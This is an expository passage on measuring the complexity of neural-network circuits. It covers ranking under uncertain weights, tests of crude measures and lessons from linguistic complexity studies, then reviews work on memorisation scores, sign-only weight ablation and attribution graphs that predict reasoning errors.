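where the likelihood is the second of these probabilities. The two terms on the right are the two parts of a two-part code. They have equal weight because together they give the length of a complete message. The same reasoning lets researchers add the bits that describe a circuit to the bits that correct its mistakes, once they have fixed the code and the test data.

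Two measures can share a unit and still be unsuitable for adding. The number of bits needed to describe a circuit's weights and the length derived from the local learning coefficient both concern how much information is needed to specify weights, so adding them would count much the same thing twice. Attention entropy is in bits per token. Multiplying it by the number of tokens gives a total in bits, but how much it counts relative to the other measure then depends on the length of the text the researchers chose. Before adding two measures in bits, researchers should be able to say what message the total describes and check that no part of the message is included twice.

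Depth isn't measured in bits, and no fact about the string and bracket circuits determines how many bits a step is worth, though a particular use might. For example, an engineer who wants to know how long a circuit takes to run could convert edges and steps into microseconds on a given computer. This would rank the circuits by running time on that computer, and the ranking could be different on another.

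### Reporting a ranking

Researchers can report all the comparisons their measures support without choosing a single set of weights for them. They should first publish the vector, the full list of scores for each mechanism, along with the unit of analysis and the type of ablation. The table adds two invented circuits, C and D, to the two published ones.

| Circuit | Edges | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 9 | 2 |
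| Counting brackets | 4 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 6 |

C and D each have more edges and more steps than either published circuit, so they rank above both at any exchange rate between edges and steps. This dominance order ranks four of the six pairs.

For each remaining pair, researchers can give the exchange rate at which the order reverses. This is the difference in edges divided by the difference in steps. C has eight more edges than D and two steps fewer, so D ranks higher if a step is worth more than four edges. The bracket circuit ranks above the string circuit if a step is worth more than five. There are therefore only three possible rankings, apart from ties at exactly four and five:

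| One step is worth | Ranking, most complex first |
|---|---|
| less than 4 edges | C, D, string, brackets |
| 4 to 5 edges | D, C, string, brackets |
| more than 5 edges | D, C, brackets, string |

These thresholds are in edges per step, so they don't depend on the other circuits in the sample, but they assume that every extra edge counts the same. A researcher who thinks that going from 10 to 20 edges matters as much as going from 100 to 200 should use the product and report thresholds for a instead.

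With three or more measures, a single threshold is not enough. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest agreeing on the lowest and highest weight for each measure and testing every comparison within those limits. Researchers need to check only the extreme combinations of weights. If each of three measures must have at least 20% of the weight, the extremes give one measure 60% and the other two 20% each. A mechanism that ranks higher than another in all three cases also ranks higher everywhere between them, because a weighted sum changes linearly with the weights. The scales must stay fixed during the test, since rescaling a measure changes what its weight means.

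The result is again a partial order, but it orders more pairs than dominance alone does. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in a later paper also called *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, show that any partial order that respects dominance and meets a few technical conditions is equivalent to agreement across some set of weights. Researchers who publish a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered may therefore already be relying on such a set, and should say which one it is.

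The scores are uncertain too, so the thresholds should come with ranges. If repeated pruning gave the string circuit between 9 and 12 edges while the other counts stayed the same, its threshold against the bracket circuit would lie between five and eight edges per step. At 12 edges, the string circuit would tie with D on size, but D would still dominate it because D has more steps.

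## Testing whether a crude measure is good enough

Every measure of complexity leaves something out. An edge count, for example, doesn't reflect what the edges do, and attention entropy is highest for a head that attends to every token equally, even though that is a simple pattern. Whether this matters depends on what researchers use the measure for.

Suppose a measure puts three out of four pairs of circuits in the right order. A team with 100 circuits and time to study ten could reasonably use it to choose which ten, since a mistake would only waste a day or two on a circuit that is harder than it looked. The measure would be poor evidence that one particular circuit is more complex than another, because it gets a quarter of such pairs wrong. It would be even worse as a training target, since training favours anything that lowers the score, whether or not it makes the network simpler.

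### Five tests

| Test | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeat the measurement with other random seeds, samples and settings | Scores for one mechanism vary as much as scores for different mechanisms |
| Agreement | Compare the ranking with one from another measure of the same property | The rankings are unrelated or opposed |
| Known cases | Score mechanisms built to be simple or complex | The simple ones do not score lower |
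| Prediction | Use the score to predict something that played no part in its definition | It does no better than an obvious alternative |
| Optimisation | Train or search for low scores, then check the mechanisms in other ways | The scores fall but nothing else gets simpler |

Johanna Nichols's total complexity scores for 68 languages range from 13.0 for Basque to 27.9 for Ingush, a language of the Caucasus. Ehret and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meaning and Measures* that this gap would mean little if the scores were so unstable that other linguists, working from other grammars, gave Basque anything from 5 to 50. For scores based on treebanks, Berdicevskis, Çöltekin and colleagues (2018) propose a way to estimate how robust each value is in *Using Universal Dependencies in cross-linguistic complexity research*.

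The agreement test applies only to measures of the same property. Edge counts and depth measure different properties, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Two measures can also agree for an uninteresting reason, such as both increasing with network size, so researchers should check whether they still agree within one network.

A crude measure can be tested on mechanisms whose complexity is already known, but training a network on an easy task does not guarantee a simple mechanism. Shaw and colleagues trained a parity network that took 2.8 million bits to describe, although a handmade one took about 870 bits. Setting the weights by hand avoids this problem, but handmade circuits may be tidier than any that training produces.

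The Flesch–Kincaid readability formula, which appears in American laws on official documents, shows how a measure can fail under optimisation:

school grade = 0.39 · (words per sentence) + 11.8 · (syllables per word) − 15.59

Under the Flesch-Kincaid formula, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word is at grade 9.9. Splitting every sentence in half lowers the grade to 6.0 without making the text any easier. The formula may still rank ordinary texts sensibly, because difficult texts tend to have longer sentences. Circuit size has a similar weakness as a measure of complexity, since a search for small circuits can find one for a task the network never learned.

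### Community size and grammar

Linguists have used crude measures to ask whether larger communities speak simpler languages, a question that doesn't require a ranking of all languages. In *Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure*, Lupyan and Dale (2010) combined speaker numbers for 2,236 languages with data from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. They chose 28 features related to inflection, such as the number of cases and whether verbs have a future form. The number of speakers helped predict 26 of these features, or 23 after controlling for language family. For most of them, languages with more speakers had less inflection, though they were more likely to require plural marking.

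Lupyan and Dale tentatively suggest that larger languages attract more adult learners, who struggle with complicated endings, and that these endings gradually disappear. They also combined the features into a single score and again found less inflection in larger languages. Because the atlas has many gaps, they scored any language with data on at least three of the 28 features.

In *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 1,291 languages, using a newer database, Grambank, and two scores instead of one. *Fusion* is how much a language attaches grammatical markers, such as prefixes and suffixes, to words. *Informativity* is the number of distinctions speakers have to make, whether or not they use attached markers to make them. For example, a Māori speaker has to choose between *tātou*, "we" including the listener,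 and *mātou*, "we" without the listener.

The researchers allowed for each language's position in the family tree and its distance from other languages. Neither score fell as the number of speakers rose, and a few models showed weak increases. Ancestry accounted for 92% of the variation in fusion and 68% of that in informativity. Southern Sotho has a high fusion score and more than 12 million speakers, over half of them non-native. East Taa, also spoken in southern Africa, has one of the lower scores and 2,500 native speakers.

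Controlling for ancestry could hide a real effect if whole language families adapted to the size of their communities long ago. But fusion showed no correlation with the number of native speakers even without these controls. Shcherbakova and colleagues also reanalysed Lupyan and Dale's combined score. With the controls, they found an extremely weak effect of −0.02, which disappeared when they required data on 35% of the features instead of 10%. The combined score therefore does badly on stability. The reanalysis does not settle whether some of the 28 features individually depend on community size.

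Other studies also suggest that the answer depends on the measure. The full title of *Language Structures May Adapt to the Sociolinguistic Environment* includes the warning that "it matters what and how you count", and Lupyan and Raviv (2024) conclude in *A cautionary note on sociodemographic predictors of linguistic complexity* that different measures and analyses give different answers. According to *Linguistic correlates of societal variation*, large, open societies seem to favour simpler morphology but more layered syntax. If so, a measure that adds morphological and syntactic complexity together could hide both effects.

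One of Lupyan and Dale's results can support opposite conclusions. They compressed translations of one document into 103 languages and found that languages with more speakers had less redundant texts (a correlation of −0.56). They took this as independent confirmation that these languages have simpler morphology. But less redundant text is harder to predict, so languages with more speakers are more complex by entropy rate. Koplenig (2019) notes this second reading in *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers*, and the later study of 2,069 languages found the same tendency. Koplenig also found that the proportion of non-native speakers seemingly makes no difference, which counts against the explanation based on adult learners even if the link with community size is real.

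### What a difference in scores can mean

Ehret and colleagues took translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into ten languages and used compression to estimate the complexity of their morphology. They scored 20 passages from each translation, which let them check whether the differences between languages were larger than the variation between passages. Finnish scored higher than French and Spanish, which both scored higher than English. French and Spanish did not differ significantly.

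They also tested whether the differences could be accidents of history. They simulated eight related languages branching off from one another while a score drifted at random, and repeated this 20 times. On average, the languages ended up with nearly the same score, so the team concluded that real differences, such as the one between English and French, must come from systematic pressures.

This doesn't follow, because random drift averages out over many histories and real languages have had only one. A single random history would usually leave English and French with different scores, and all 20 passages in each language would reflect the difference. A fairer test would compare the real gaps with the gaps within each simulated history.

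Their survey of earlier research is more convincing. In 21 studies, they found 36 cases in which researchers used a complexity measure to test an explanation. In 24 of these, the explanation was about difficulty for speakers or learners, but the measure described only the language. In one example they give of how this can mislead, Muthukrishna and Henrich cited Lupyan and Dale as having shown that adults more easily learn the morphology of languages with more speakers. Lupyan and Dale had shown only that this morphology is simpler, and suggested easier learning as a possible reason. Using their result as evidence of easier learning would be circular.

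Ehret and colleagues recommend stating which kind of difficulty a measure should reflect, measuring that difficulty directly, and calculating how well the two correlate. If the correlation is strong and likely to hold for other data, the measure can serve as an approximation. Psycholinguists have done this within single languages. One study took nine scores for how strongly two words go together, as in "vast majority", and compared them with the time people took to read the word pairs. It identified the two scores that best predicted reading time.

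The same procedure would work for circuits, comparing each circuit's edge count with the time people take to understand it. With 20 circuits, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so detecting a weaker one would require more circuits.

A higher complexity score doesn't always mean greater difficulty. More syntax rules may make a language harder to produce but easier to understand, because they make sentences more explicit. Similarly, when researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, the description with fewer pieces took them longer to find.

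### Detecting memorised examples

Wang and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, which is based on the loss around the trained weights, to rank attention heads. *Interpreting Complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead calculates it for a single input x:

score(x) = nβ · (average loss on x with disturbed weights − loss on x with trained weights)

If a network has memorised an input, small changes to the weights should harm its answer more than if it applies a general rule. To test this, the author trained a small network on images of handwritten digits after giving 10% of them the wrong label. The network could learn those labels only by memorising them, which made them known cases of memorisation. The mislabelled images had clearly higher scores for sensitivity to weight changes.

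The author also recorded how each image's loss changed at every step of the sampling, and trained a simple classifier on these records. The classifier identified mislabelled images with over 95% accuracy, and 96% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. The second figure is more informative because, if 10% of the test images were mislabelled, calling every label correct would already be 90% accurate.

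In a network trained on correct labels, the highest scores went mostly to misshapen or ambiguous digits. The scores did not correlate with the network's original loss on each image, so they provide information that this simpler measure does not. In another small network, which did arithmetic with remainders, multiplying by zero had the lowest scores and multiplying two-digit numbers had much higher ones.

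The evidence from a language model is weaker. The author trained GPT-Neo on children's stories with some unusual passages mixed in, such as a sentence followed by "RASP" ten times. Of the 11 texts whose scores the post lists, the four memorised ones scored above 250 and the seven ordinary stories scored below 220. If the scores were unrelated to memorisation, the four memorised texts would take the top four places only once in 330 times. But the memorised texts were also strange, which may partly explain their scores. Strange texts that the model had never seen would have been a useful control. The author adds that simpler gradient-based methods can also detect these passages.

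Scores can also change with the sampling setting. In the arithmetic network, the scores for multiplication showed no clear pattern when the sampling tolerated large rises in loss, but under a stricter setting, problems with particular answers got low scores. The author suggests that each setting reveals a different level of structure. This may be right, but someone who wants a ranking still has to justify the choice of setting.

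The author also grouped inputs by how their losses changed during sampling. Images with the same label formed tight groups even in an untrained network, so these groups can't reflect anything the network had learned. Repeating an analysis on an untrained network is an easy way to detect patterns that come from the method itself.

### Task difficulty and the signs of weights

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, measure how much accuracy a network loses when they replace every weight with its sign, +1 or −1:

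complexity = accuracy with trained weights − accuracy with signs only

They trained small networks to distinguish two kinds of image, with 100 random starting points for each task, and used an image-similarity score to classify pairs as easy or hard. With signs only, networks trained to distinguish 0 from 7 stayed accurate, while those trained to distinguish 7 from 9 fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both kinds were highly accurate before the change, so their original accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

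The spread of the weights, an even cruder measure, failed on these known cases. For digits, the easy task produced a narrower spread than the hard one, but for pictures of clothing it produced a wider spread.

The team then measured the loss of accuracy for every pair of digits and compared it with the loss from another change, which shuffles the connections but keeps their signs. The rank correlation was 0.96. Both changes keep the signs and discard most of the information about the sizes of the weights, so agreement with a measure that didn't depend on signs would be stronger evidence.

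The measure also has a problem when it compares parts of one network. In a language model that labels names in text, early layers lost more performance than later ones. The early layers may do more delicate work, but their errors also pass through all the later layers, as Jankowski and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference may reflect position instead of complexity.

The measure would probably fail under optimisation. Other researchers have trained networks with binary weights from the start, and these can be about as accurate as ordinary networks on small tests. Such a network would lose little or no accuracy when its weights were replaced by their signs, so even a hard task would get a low score.

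### Predicting reasoning errors

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used measures of graphs to predict errors in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the model's layers of neurons with *transcoders*, networks that imitate a layer but use only a few learned features at a time. For each reasoning step, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the input tokens and active features influenced one another and the output. They kept only the parts of the graph responsible for most of the influence.

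They then described each graph with numbers such as how many features were active, how strongly they were active, and how densely they were connected. A classifier learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. The table gives the probability, in percent, that it rated a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would give 50. The alternatives used the model's output probabilities or its activations.

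| Task | Best alternative | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task (better of two) | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 69.6 | 90.5 |
| Word problems | 62.6 | 70.2 | 57.0 | 70.6 |

On each task, the classifier trained on that task beat every alternative, so the graphs contain information about errors. But on arithmetic and word problems, a classifier trained on a different task did worse than the best alternative, so a graph that suggests an error in one task may be normal in another.

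Whether the classifier is good enough again depends on the use. In the logic task, 20 in 10,000 steps (0.2%) were wrong. To catch 19 of those 20, the classifier would also flag about 7,900 correct steps. This makes it useless as an alarm, but its performance is still evidence that the graphs of wrong steps differ from those of correct ones. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool and consider it too computationally demanding for routine checking.

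The results are weaker evidence about complexity than about errors. On arithmetic, removing the measures of the graph's shape lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measures of individual features' strength and influence lowered it to 88.3. Shape seems to matter least, although the groups of measures may overlap, so removing one group at a time can understate its value.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected two errors by changing single features. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) but multiplied by 7 too early. When the team switched off a feature associated with multiplication, the model did the addition first and got the right answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake, but it doesn't show that the graph's complexity contributed.

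Studies of other tasks found larger differences in graph shape. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset from models given relevant documents. Graphs for correct answers were deep and densely connected, while those for wrong answers were shallow and sparse, with influence concentrated in a few nodes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) similarly found that, in one failed mathematics problem, most of the influence came from the start-of-text marker and very little from the reasoning. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that measures such as path depth differed on average between 50 correct and 100 invented answers about images.

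These results are a reason not to treat a simple graph as a sign of a good mechanism, since a model that ignores its documents may have a simpler graph than one that reads them. But half the answers in the retrieval study were wrong by design, so its comparison doesn't show how many false alarms the measures would cause where errors are rare.

### Whether to start with a crude measure

The dispute over community size is a good argument for starting with a crude measure. Lupyan and Dale's score was specific enough for other researchers to test, and when the results conflicted, they had to say what they meant by complexity. Hedvig Skirgård, one of Shcherbakova's co-authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *The evolution of complex grammars* that many of the disagreements result from different definitions. The team therefore measured fusion and informativity separately. *What is simple is actually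 quite complex* (Raviv, Peckre and Boeckx, 2022) describes a similar conflict between fields. Larger groups seem to simplify some aspects of human language, but researchers who study animals report that larger groups have more complex communication. The paper traces part of this conflict to terminology, a problem that might have gone unnoticed if neither field had made a definite claim.

The argument against crude measures is that researchers may keep studying whatever is easiest to count. Lupyan and Dale could use only features that the atlas recorded, and a language could get a score from just three of them. In interpretability, counting a circuit's edges is much easier than timing how long people take to understand it, so researchers could spend years reducing edge counts without learning whether the circuits had become easier to understand. The risk grows when researchers train networks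 to have low scores, because the measure then also determines which mechanisms they can study.

The linguists' experience suggests that starting with a crude measure is reasonable if other people can check it. Lupyan gave the scores behind the 2010 study to Shcherbakova's team, who found that the result depended on how much missing data they allowed and then published the scores. Interpretability researchers could allow similar checks by publishing their circuits and the results of every search, including those that failed. They could also say in advance which result would make them abandon the measure. For example, they might abandon edge counts if a timing study found that people understood larger circuits just as quickly as smaller ones.
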